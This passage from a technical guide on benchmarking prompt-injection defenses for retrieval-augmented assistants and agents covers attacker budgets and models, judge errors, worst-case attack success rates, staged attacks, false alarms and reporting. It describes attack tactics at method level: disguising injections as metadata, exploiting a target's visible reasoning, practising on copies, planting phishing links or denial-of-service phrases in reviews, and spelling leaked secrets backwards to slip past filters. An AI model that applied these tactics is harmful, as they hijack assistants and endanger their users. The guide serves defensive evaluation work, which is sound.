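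Some papers instead give the average number of tries before the first success. In the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that teams needed an average of 89 submissions to beat the text classifier and 506 to beat an LLM that checked the emails. The standard deviations were 426 and 948, so a few very persistent teams must have pulled the averages up. Unlike ASR@k, these averages can be skewed in this way, and they leave out every team that never succeeded.

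Evaluations should also state the unit of k, because one of Deep and colleagues' rounds contains ten queries, while one PIArena iteration can contain 20. Results can also depend on how an attack uses its tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing their number and arrangement reversed the ranking of two attacks.

Models sample their answers at random, so the same attack text can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. A fair baseline for an adaptive attack with 100 queries is therefore the Direct attack sent 100 times unchanged, which shows whether adapting the text works better than repeating it. In the jailbreak study, repeating requests unchanged eventually succeeded for 50% of the goals, according to the stricter of two automatic checks.

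### The attacker model

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the model that ran the swarm. The table gives the share of cases that resisted 150 queries.

| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
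| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The choice of attacker hardly matters on a weak target, because all four break nearly everything, but it determines the result on Argon. A tester with only the 3.6 Flash attacker would have made 15,000 queries without success and could have reported that Argon was immune. A confidence interval would not have prevented this mistake, since no successes in 100 cases gives an upper limit of about 3%, and the stronger attacker broke 13%. The interval accounts for chance in which cases the tester drew, but not for how the results would change with a better attacker.

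A serious limitation of PIArena's Strategy results is that Geng and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, as the attacker. The high ASRs are still valid because the attacks worked, but the low ones, such as 0.21 for SecAlign++, may understate what a stronger attacker could achieve. PISmith later broke SecAlign++ in nearly every case.

According to Kurakin and colleagues, Argon's agents checked the shared results more often and focused on promising ideas sooner. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. A RAG attacker could use the same tactic by presenting the warranty website as the place to confirm the answer about the kettle.

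Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill at other kinds of hacking predicts skill at prompt injection, but the evidence is weak. Of the five attackers they compared, Argon scored far higher than the rest on a test of exploiting software bugs and also broke the most cases. But GLM-5.3 scored 54% on that test and Kimi K3 scored 32%, and each broke only about 3% of the cases on Argon.

An attacker model can also fail because it refuses to write attacks. Jain and colleagues say such refusals limit what their benchmark can find. In their study, Opus won 53 of 315 contests as the attacker, Gemini won 38, and GPT-5.4 won 17. A tester should read some of the attacker's output before concluding that the defense did well.

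Using several attackers may help, though less than Jain and colleagues imply. They report that pooling all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but the pool also used three times as many contests. Free-form texts almost never repeat, so the pooled figure is the sum of the three counts. With Opus as the target, that is 15 + 3 + 7 = 25, while three runs of the best attacker would probably have given about 45. The number of scenarios broken at least once is more informative. Adding the other two attackers to the Opus attacker left that number at 7 for the Opus target and raised it from 8 to 9 for GPT-5.4 and from 9 to 12 for Gemini. A limited budget should be spent on the strongest attacker available.

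### What the attacker can see

The earlier comparison of defenses covered what information each one reveals. An evaluator still has to choose how much of that information to give the attacker.

| Feedback | What it shows | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The author of a document in someone else's private system |
| Refusal or answer | Whether the system blocked the text or ignored it | A reviewer who can also question the assistant |
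| Cleaned text | Which words the defense removed | Anyone running a public defense on their own computer |
| Visible reasoning | Why the model did or didn't comply | A user of a product that displays it, or anyone running an open model that writes it out |

Kurakin and colleagues tested the last row with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and 150 queries. When the attacker could read the target's reasoning, the share of cases in which the target resisted fell from 100% to 92% on Argon and from 73% to 61% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the two older Gemini models it fell by only two points. Reading the reasoning seems to help the attacker most when the target is hard to break, perhaps because on an easy target the attacker has little left to learn.

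Jain and colleagues measured the effect of feedback more directly on three of their scenarios. An attacker that was given its earlier attempts and the target's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. With the same 15 tries but no history, it never succeeded. The attacker without history had no record of the wordings it had already used, and may have kept writing the same thing. The Strategy attack gets its variety from ten prepared disguises, which may explain why feedback seemed to add little to it against several defenses. The benefit also depended on the attacker, as Opus won 11 of the 13 contests and GPT-5.4 won the other two.

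A target is harder to attack when it keeps earlier attempts in its context. In another of their experiments, keeping them lowered the ASR from 57% to 31%. A RAG assistant normally processes a planted document in a new conversation for each customer, so the harsher setting, which resets the target before each attempt, is the right one.

#### Practice on a copy

The kettle reviewer can query the system by posing as a customer, but many attackers who plant text, such as the job applicant with the doctored résumé, can't query it. If their text contains a phishing link, they still get some feedback, because their own server records who visits the link.

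A realistic test of a public defense should give the attacker feedback, because a real attacker can practice on their own copy and post only the wording that worked.

The value of such practice depends on how closely the copy matches the target. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them on all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had first worked on and in 12% of trials on the others. Transfer between models depended heavily on direction. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini 72% of the time, but those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time. An attacker without an exact copy should therefore practice on a model that is harder to attack than the target.

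The swarm's database of strategies gives similar evidence. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a database that stayed empty, the attack failed in 35% of cases. Filling the database beforehand by practicing on an older Gemini model made almost no difference (34%). When the database started empty but grew after each success on the target, the attack failed in only 5% of cases. The number of queries per case was the same, so the per-case budget does not reflect this learning. The tester should also report the total number of queries and whether the attacker carried anything from one case to the next.

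It makes sense to run two tests of a RAG defense. In the first, the attacker queries the live system and sees only its answers and refusals. In the second, the attacker practices on a copy with full feedback, then chooses one text per case and gets a single try on the live system. The second test matters more for planted documents, and its report should include the practice budget and how the copy differs from the live system.

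### The judge

PIArena uses Qwen3-4B as the default target, the attacker and the judge. The judge receives the injected task and the response, and outputs yes if the response completes the task and no otherwise. A yes ends the attack on that case.

If an attack stops as soon as the judge reports success, a false positive matters more than a false negative. After a missed success, the attack continues and will often succeed again, but a false success ends the attack before anyone can find out whether it would have worked.

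#### How false successes add up

Geng and colleagues checked 100 random verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. That doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the two errors could have gone either way, but suppose the judge wrongly says yes to 2% of failed attempts. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k failed attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 2% for one failed attempt, 18% for ten and 64% for 50. A defense with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.10 would appear to have an ASR of 0.26 after ten attempts and 0.67 after 50. The judge overestimates ASR most for strong defenses, because they produce the most failed attempts that it can mislabel.

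Fifty is a realistic number. With one candidate per strategy and four rounds of revision, the fewest that fit the published iteration counts, a failed Strategy case gives the judge 50 chances to end it wrongly. (The remaining queries in phase 2 only re-run old texts to see why they failed.)

The assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic for at least some of the data. On the long version of HotpotQA, SecAlign++ had a Strategy ASR of 0.02. Independent errors could hardly have occurred in more than about one verdict in 2,500 there, because a higher rate would by itself have pushed the ASR above 0.02. The results on Dolly's question-answering cases are less reassuring. The judge found a success in 1% of SecAlign++'s answers to clean contexts. If errors at that rate were independent, 50 attempts would produce false successes in 39% of cases, and the reported ASR is only 0.30.

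Much of that 1% probably comes from cases where the user's task and the injected task overlap. These errors recur on the same cases, so repeated attempts add few new ones. But the attack can still increase errors because it keeps rewriting until the judge reports a success, which means it searches for false positives as well as real successes. For example, the judge might count an answer that quotes the phishing link to warn the customer. The response can also repeat the attacker's words, which puts injected text into the judge's own prompt.

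Studies of jailbreaks show how much the choice of judge can distort results. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unchanged requests, a check for refusal phrases alone gave a success rate of 100%, a judge based on Qwen3 gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave 42%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected ASRs by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that samples many attempts from the highest ASR to the lowest. Judging whether text is harmful is harder than spotting a link to a warranty website, so judge errors should be smaller in a RAG test, but they could still change the ranking of attacks.

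#### Better checks

The precaution that requires the least effort is a dummy run, in which the tester asks the defended system each question k times with no injection and counts the questions for which the judge marks at least one answer as a successful attack. This measures how the judge's false positives accumulate over k ordinary answers, but it misses false positives that the attack finds by searching for them.

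A second judge, from a different family of models, only has to review the attempts that the first one marks as successes. If each judge has a false-positive rate of 2% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04% of failed attempts, and the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts will fall from 64% to 2%. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller. The second judge has to run during the attack, so that the search can continue after it rejects a success.

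The tester can also choose injected tasks that a simple program can check. Kurakin and colleagues count a success only if the model calls the right tool with all the right argument names, the right numbers and nearly identical text. In a question-answering test, each case could have its own made-up web address, product name or error code.

Exact rules still need careful definitions. Jain and colleagues mostly checked particular fields of the output and counted 108 successes in 945 contests. When they searched the whole output for forbidden strings, they counted 152. Fewer attacks succeeded against Opus than against GPT-5.4 under the first rule (25 versus 30), but more did under the second (48 versus 34). In some of the extra successes, the output only repeated a string that the attacker had supplied.

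A rule can also miss the same attacks that the defense misses. Deep and colleagues found no leaks in 15,000 attacks on systems that blocked any response containing text from the secret instructions. Their scoring looked for much the same text, so it would have missed almost any leak that the filter missed, including a password spelled backwards.

People should read the reported successes, or a random sample if there are too many. Suppose the judge reports 60 successes in 200 cases and a person confirms 45. Multiplying the ASR of 0.30 by the judge's precision of 0.75 gives 0.225, which is a lower limit because the attack stopped early on the other 15 cases and might have succeeded later. If the judge missed no real successes, the true ASR is between 0.225 and 0.30.

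Finally, the tester should replay each winning prompt, say ten times. One failed replay doesn't rule out a real success, since real successes often fail to repeat. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, winning sequences worked again in only 44% of trials on Opus. The replay rate also matters because many customers will read an answer based on the same review. A prompt that works nine times in ten is a much bigger problem for the shop than one that worked once in 90 tries, although both count as one broken case in the ASR.

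### What to release

Most adaptive attacks stay private, so outsiders can rarely check an adaptive ASR. When a developer reports a low ASR without releasing the attack, readers cannot tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak.

Geng and colleagues released PIArena's code, including the ten strategy prompts. They argue that Strategy builds on known techniques and adds no fundamentally new capability. They also criticize the search attack by Nasr and colleagues for lacking reproducible code and enough technical detail. Jain and colleagues released their scenarios, scoring code, baseline attackers and 945 transcripts.

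The case for publishing attacks like Strategy is fairly strong. Anyone with a capable language model could write ten similar disguises in an afternoon, while developers gain a test they can run before release. The case is weaker for collections of prompts that work on systems in use, since an attacker can paste them directly. Stored strategies are also risky. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the prepared database raised the weaker attacker's ASR from 9% to 27% but the stronger attacker's only from 65% to 66%. Publishing such a database would mainly help less capable attackers, and a well-equipped evaluator would lose little without it.

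A sensible compromise is to publish the search code but withhold the stored strategies, any trained attacker model and the prompts that work against current products, at least until the products' developers have had time to respond. The researchers could give the withheld material to an independent laboratory to confirm the result. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of each successful prompt, a short code computed from its text, to prove later that they had not changed the prompt.

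Researchers can still publish the test conditions. Readers need the exact versions of the target, attacker and judge, the query limits, the stopping rule, the feedback given to the attacker, and the judge's prompt. Publishing the number of the first successful query for each case would also let anyone redraw the ASR@k graph without seeing the attacks.

Researchers should also keep every response from the target. Once a company changes or withdraws a closed model, nobody can repeat the attack, but a better judge can still rescore the saved responses. Jain and colleagues did not save the target's responses in their replay experiment, so nobody can check whether their 67% would hold under a different scoring rule.

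## Scoring a defense across attack families

After the attacks, the tester has an ASR for each defense against each attack and still has to decide which defense is better. PIArena's three RAG datasets make a good worked example because they resemble the shop's assistant more closely than the other ten do.

### One set of results, two rankings

The table averages the results that Geng and colleagues published for NQ, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. Each dataset has 100 cases, so an ASR of 0.04 here means 12 hijacked answers out of 300.

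| Defense | ASR, Combined | ASR, Direct | ASR, Strategy | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| PISanitizer | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PromptGuard | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| PIGuard | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| DataFilter | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DataSentinel | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| PromptArmor | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
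| Attention Tracker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Attention Tracker blocks nearly every question, clean or not, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of usable defenses.

The other seven defenses rank in the order of the table under both the Combined and Direct attacks. This agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is reliable, because the Combined attack is the Direct attack with some text in front of it.

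Under Strategy, PISanitizer falls from second place to sixth. DataSentinel rises from sixth to second, even though its ASR increased from 0.29 under Combined to 0.43, because the ASR of five other defenses increased far more.

Ranks can make small differences look large. Under Combined, SecAlign++ let through 12 attacks and PISanitizer 13, so first and second place are effectively tied. DataFilter and DataSentinel are also close, at 85 and 88. PISanitizer's fall in rank does reflect a large change, from 13 attacks let through to 280.

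SecAlign++ still ranks first, but only against these three attacks. The learned attack from *PISmith* succeeded against it 92% of the time with a single attempt on the same datasets. GCG also did much better against it than Strategy did on MultiNews.

### What an average over attacks hides

PISanitizer and DataSentinel have nearly the same ASR averaged over the three attacks (0.36 and 0.35), but Strategy succeeds more than twice as often against one as against the other. The average is the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the three attacks at random, which real attackers don't do.

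The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds a second template, and every defense gets the same score on it as on Combined. PISanitizer's average drops to 0.28 and DataSentinel's to 0.33, so PISanitizer now looks better. A developer could lower almost any defense's average by adding attacks that the defense already stops.

Some composite scores mix even less compatible things. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Shaheer, Islam and colleagues, 2025) ranks attacks by averaging a detector's false positive and false negative rates. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5 on this measure. When *PromptSleuth* (2025) added new attack techniques to its test, known-answer detection raised no false alarms and missed every attack, which would score 0.5. The other composite in *Beyond the Benchmark* averages attack success with the model's performance without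 an attack, so a high value could mean either a dangerous attack or a capable model.

### Taking the best attack for each case

A better rule comes from research on image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and averaging over the best attack for each image. For prompt injection, this becomes

worst-case ASR = (1/n) Σ_i max_a s_i(a)

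where s_i(a) is 1 if attack a succeeded on case i and 0 if it failed. A case counts as broken if any attack broke it.

The worst-case ASR counts a case as broken if any attack breaks it, so it can be higher than the highest ASR in the row. Suppose Combined breaks cases 1 to 20 out of 100, and Direct breaks cases 15 to 34. Each attack has an ASR of 0.20, but together they break 34 cases, so the worst-case ASR is 0.34.

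Published tables usually give only the rate for each attack, which is not enough to compute the worst case but does limit it:

max_a ASR(a) ≤ worst-case ASR ≤ min(1, Σ_a ASR(a))

On NQ, PIGuard has an ASR of 0.23 under Combined and 0.21 under Direct. If Combined also broke every case that Direct broke, the static worst case is 0.23. If the two attacks never broke the same case, it is 0.44. If their successes were independent, it would be about 0.39. The true value is probably somewhat lower than that, because some documents are easier to hijack with any wording.

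Applying the same limits to all three attacks on each RAG dataset, and then averaging, gives these ranges:

| Defense | Lowest possible worst-case ASR | Highest possible worst-case ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SecAlign++ | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| DataSentinel | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| DataFilter | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| PIGuard | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| PromptGuard | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| PISanitizer | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| PromptArmor | 0.95 | 1.00 |

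DataSentinel ranks second under Strategy, but its range is so wide that it may not rank second in the worst case. Anyone with the result of each attack on each case could check this quickly, which is a good reason to publish those results.

Adding an attack can never lower the worst-case ASR, so a developer can't improve a defense's score by adding attacks that are easy to stop. Using the worst case also prevents a weak adaptive attack from making a defense look better. Where Strategy did worse than Direct, as with DataFilter on GovReport, the worst-case ASR is still at least as high as the Direct ASR. Athalye and colleagues treat such results as a warning that the stronger attack has got stuck and needs to be fixed.

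Under this rule, every extra attack gives the judge another chance to report a false success. Defenses can be compared only if the tester ran the same attacks on all of them.

The worst-case ASR describes an attacker who can practice on a copy of the system first and choose the best attack for each document. An attacker who posts a single review without practice has to pick one wording, so the highest ASR of any one attack is a better measure of that threat. It makes sense to report both.

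### Attacking in stages

Running every attack on every case takes many queries when one of the attacks may need 90. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) run their attacks in three stages, and each later stage targets only the cases that earlier stages failed to break. They tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where an AI agent works in an office chat system, but the method would work equally well for RAG.

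Stage 1 uses an existing AgentDojo attack. Stage 2 uses seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In stage 3, an LLM with information about the defense rewrites the injection over ten rounds, using the defense's feedback and examples of earlier successes and failures. The table gives the percentage of all cases that each stage broke.

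| Defense | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Cumulative ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

The Sanitizer, the team's own defense, is an LLM that rewrites tool outputs to leave out suspected injections. The cumulative ASR is the worst-case ASR over the three stages, but it takes less compute to measure.

Stage 3, the adaptive attack, added 17.5 percentage points against the Sanitizer and 3.5 against PromptArmor. These figures exaggerate how much better it did against the Sanitizer, because stages 1 and 2 had left 87.5% of cases unbroken there and only 28% against PromptArmor. Stage 3 broke one in five of the remaining cases against the Sanitizer and about one in eight against PromptArmor.

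Staging also hides how well the later attacks would do on their own. For example, stage 3 might have broken most of the cases that stage 2 broke first. A tester can measure this by running all the stages on a random tenth of the cases.

For PIArena, the natural order is Direct, Combined, Strategy. Strategy would then have to run on at most 28% of the RAG cases with no defense, but on at least 85% with PISanitizer. Staging therefore saves least on the defenses that do best in static tests.

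### False alarms

Two defenses with the same ASR can have very different effects on utility. In tests on AI agents, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found an ASR of 7.5% for both PromptArmor and a DeBERTa classifier. The agent's utility was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier.

Ordinary clean questions may not reveal how often a detector raises false alarms. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a set of harmless texts called NotInject to measure this. They looked for words that rank much higher in attacks than in ordinary text, such as "ignore", and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing them. The set has 113 sentences with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. PromptGuard and three other open detectors each labeled fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly.

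A detector that never flags anything would score 100% on NotInject, so a NotInject score means little without the share of attacks the detector catches. Li and Liu plot both, along with accuracy on ordinary clean text.

They also describe a way to reduce the problem. After training a detector, they feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any token it flags reveals a bias. They then generate 1,000 harmless texts from the flagged tokens and add them to the training data. PIGuard seems to be a later version of this detector, since it shares two authors and the name of the training method. This training would help explain PIGuard's clean utility of 0.93 on the RAG datasets, almost the same as with no defense.

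Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively. However, the sentences are short and do not resemble a retrieved manual.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, show why success on such a set may not carry over. They report F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on their ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless texts on security topics from public collections. They then tried every possible threshold for three kinds of detector they had trained. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and at most 10% false alarms on the public texts. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data removed almost all false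 alarms on texts written in a similar way, but left most of those on the public texts.

Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult texts, so the one-third rate does not estimate what a shop would see. Still, harmless test texts should come from a source the detector's developer did not look at, such as the shop's own manuals.

When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of clean retrieved contexts, mostly ones with instruction-like text such as technical documentation, and considers this rate acceptable for most applications. Suppose a shop's customers ask 10,000 questions, 10 of them retrieve an injected passage, and the defense catches 9. It also flags about 569 clean contexts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If the system refuses to answer whenever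 there is an alarm, it prevents at most 9 hijackings but leaves about 569 questions with clean contexts unanswered.

### Utility under attack for detectors

PIArena does not report utility under attack for detectors. *AgentArmor* (2025), a defense that stops an agent's whole run when it finds an attack, also compares utility only on clean cases. This convention favors detectors because it leaves out the legitimate requests that go unanswered when they block an attack. For example, a customer who asks whether a kettle switches itself off gets a refusal instead of an answer.

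Leaving the figure out also hides an attack. A competitor who wants to stop the assistant from answering questions about a kettle can paste a well-known attack phrase into a review, and the detector will block every question that retrieves that review. This would count as a success for the defense under PIArena's ASR, even though denying the user access is one of PIArena's four attack goals.

Defenses with almost the same attack success rate (ASR) can differ greatly in utility. On SQuAD v2, the Combined attack hijacks the undefended model in 97% of cases but never succeeds when PromptGuard screens the input. Because PromptGuard doesn't change the backend, it must have blocked nearly all of those 97%, so at most about 3% of users get an answer. PISanitizer has an ASR of 0.01 on the same cases and a utility of 0.95.

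Scoring every refusal as a failed task solves the measurement problem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that a detector on AgentDojo with GPT-4o lowered the ASR from 58% to 8%, but also lowered clean utility from 83% to 41% and utility under attack from 50% to 21%. A RAG system could avoid much of this loss by dropping only the flagged passage and answering from the other four, so that version is worth testing too.

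Utility under attack can also fall for reasons other than the model obeying the injection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could have completed them. Other tasks counted a correct message as a failure if the agent had also sent a second one. Fixing both problems raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 61% to 72%. In RAG, a malicious review that ranks in the top five displaces a genuine passage, which may have contained the answer. To separate the effect of displacement from that of obedience, the tester can run the same questions with a harmless review in place of the malicious one.

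### Plotting ASR against utility

A plot of clean utility against attack success rate (ASR) shows both measures for each defense. In such a plot, *PISmith* found no defense that combined high utility with a low ASR under its learned attack. Defenses either kept their utility but broke easily, or resisted the attack better but lost much of their utility.

The tester should draw a separate plot for each attack, because which defenses do well depends on the attack. Under the Combined attack, PISanitizer has higher utility and a lower attack success rate than PromptGuard, DataFilter and DataSentinel. Under the Strategy attack, PIGuard has about the same utility as PISanitizer and a lower attack success rate.

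It helps to add a line for a useless defense. Imagine software that picks a fixed share of the questions at random and always refuses them. It lowers ASR and utility in the same proportion, so it lies on the line

ASR = a₀ · u / u₀

where u is its clean utility, and a₀ and u₀ are the ASR and clean utility with no defense. A defense above this line is worse than refusing at random.

On the RAG datasets under Strategy, PromptGuard is above the random-refusal line. Its ASR is 0.88, while random refusal with the same utility, 0.71, would have an ASR of 0.75. On MS-MARCO, PromptGuard lowers clean utility from 0.97 to 0.51, so it must have blocked at least 46 of the 100 clean contexts. Yet Strategy succeeded in 72 cases, so for at least 18 questions, PromptGuard blocked the clean documents but let them through when they contained an injection. Under Combined, PromptGuard is far below the line.

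The choice between two defenses below the line depends on how much harm a hijacked answer does. Compared with PIGuard, SecAlign++ loses another 0.17 of clean utility and lowers the Strategy ASR by another 0.69. If one question in 1,000 retrieves an injection, SecAlign++ is the better choice only if a hijacked answer is about 245 times as bad as a lost one. A wrong kettle recommendation seems unlikely to be that harmful, but a phishing link may well be. The calculation ignores utility on contaminated questions, and it favors SecAlign++ by assuming that nobody uses a learned attack.

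### Intervals and paired tests

With 100 cases per dataset, chance matters. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this for a rate. If s of n attacks succeed and p = s/n, the 95% interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),  with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate runs from about 2% to 11% for 5 successes in 100 attempts. For the 12 successes in 300 that SecAlign++ had under the Combined attack, it runs from 2.3% to 6.9%.

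*AttackEval* (2026) instead uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results and measures how much the rate varies. The bootstrap can mislead with samples as small as the paper's 25 prompts per attack category. If none of 25 attacks succeeds, every resample also contains no successes, so the interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval goes up to 13%. *AttackEval* also counts an attack as successful if it gets past the filter, whether or not a model would obey it, so its "ASR" is what other papers call a false negative rate.

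Comparing two defenses by checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because both defenses faced the same cases. Suppose attacks break defense A in 30 of 100 cases and defense B in 20. The intervals, 22% to 40% and 13% to 29%, overlap. A paired test looks only at cases where the results differ. Let b be the number that only A lost and c the number that only B lost. If the defenses were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is

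2 · Σ_{j ≤ min(b,c)} C(b+c, j) / 2^(b+c)

where C(b+c, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of b+c. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If b is 12 and c is 2, the probability is 0.013, and B is very likely better. If b is 25 and c is 15, it is 0.15, and the difference could easily be luck. Both splits produce the same ASRs of 0.30 and 0.20, so a reader who has only those two figures can't tell which applies.

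For a static attack on fixed cases, the paired test is enough. An adaptive attack's search varies from run to run, so the tester should repeat it with different random seeds. Cases that share a document are not independent, so it is safer to resample whole documents.

These intervals also help interpret published results that don't include them. All the ASRs in *The Devil is in the Context* are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each was measured on about 40 cases. CaMeL's 2.5% and PromptArmor's 7.5% would then be one and three successful attacks, too few to say that CaMeL is safer.

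### Checking published numbers

A few simple checks catch many of the mistakes that even careful papers contain. The PIArena paper is useful for practicing these checks because Geng and colleagues published the full table.

The easiest check is to compare the text with the table. This shows, for example, that the 52% and 51% given in the text as DataFilter's attack success rates (ASRs) are its utilities, so quoting the text makes DataFilter look much worse than it is. PromptArmor's ASR under Direct is given in the text as 56% but in the table as 0.50. The 0.56 in the table is PromptArmor's utility under Combined.

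Some pairs of results can't both be right, or at least need an explanation. For example, SecAlign++ has zero utility under Strategy on the long datasets, even where the attack hardly ever worked. On SQuAD v2, its utility is 0.91 under Strategy and 0.84 with no attack, and it is odd for an attack to improve the answers. This is possibly because several of the ten strategies mention the user's question again, which may prompt the model to answer it.

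An average over datasets with different metrics can hide a large loss on one of them. PIArena's average clean utility of 0.74 combines verdicts from an LLM judge with measures such as ROUGE-L, the overlap between a summary and a reference text. The undefended model's ROUGE-L score on MultiNews is 0.19, so a defense that halved that score would lower the 13-dataset average by less than 0.01. Dividing each score by the undefended score on the same dataset makes such losses visible. For example, SecAlign++ keeps 36% of the undefended score on the code dataset LCC and all of it on MultiNews.

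This comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same base model, and for SecAlign++ they may not. PIArena's default backend is Qwen3-4B, while SecAlign++ is probably Meta SecAlign 8B, which Meta released as an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Part of the drop in clean utility from 0.94 to 0.76 could therefore come from the change of model. Meta's example code runs the same prompt with and without the adapter, so a tester can get the right baseline with little extra work.

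Claims in abstracts deserve the same suspicion. Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on four benchmarks, but their table lists an ASR of 16% for the Sanitizer on one of them, Agent Security Bench. They attribute this to the benchmark, which counts harmless tool calls as successful attacks, and they may be right. The benchmark also forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When they removed this step, the undefended agent's ASR fell from 74% to 9%, so most of the original ASR came from the benchmark's design. Even so, their staged attack later broke the Sanitizer in 30% of cases.

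### A reporting template

The template has two parts. The first describes the test.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence giving the task, the attacker, the query budget and the worst-case ASR |
| System | Versions of the backend, retriever and defense; all thresholds; where the prompt puts retrieved text |
| Baseline | The same backend without the defense; for a retrained model, the model before training |
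| Cases | Number, source and length; attack goals; position of the injection; whether a retriever fetched it, and how often |
| Attacker | What they can write, know and see; any practice on a copy |
| Attacks | All static and adaptive attacks; attacker model; queries per case and in total; stopping rule |
| Judge | Model or rule, prompt, and error rate from a human check |
| Utility | The measure used for each dataset; how refusals count |
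| Overlap with training | Attacks and harmless texts that the defense's developers trained on |
| Files | Result of every attack on every case, number of the first successful query, saved responses |

The second part gives the results, here PIArena's figures for PIGuard on the 100 NQ cases, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. A tester would still have to measure the entries marked "missing."

| Measure | No defense | PIGuard |
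|---|---|---|
| ASR with no attack (judge's false successes) | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) |
| ASR, Direct | 0.49 (0.39–0.59) | 0.21 (0.14–0.30) |
| ASR, Combined | 0.68 (0.58–0.76) | 0.23 (0.16–0.32) |
| ASR, Strategy, at full budget | 1.00 (0.96–1.00) | 0.87 (0.79–0.92) |
| ASR, Strategy, after 1 and 10 queries | missing | missing |
| ASR, attack designed for this defense | missing | missing |
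| Worst-case ASR, static attacks | between 0.68 and 1.00 | between 0.23 and 0.44 |
| Worst-case ASR, all attacks | 1.00 | between 0.87 and 1.00 |
| ASR, knowledge corruption (separate) | 0.81 (0.72–0.87) | 0.81 (0.72–0.87) |
| Clean utility | 0.91 (0.84–0.95) | 0.91 (0.84–0.95) |
| Utility under Combined, refusals count as failures | 0.83 (0.74–0.89) | missing |
| False alarms on instruction-heavy documents | none possible | missing |
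| Paired test against the next-best defense | not applicable | missing |
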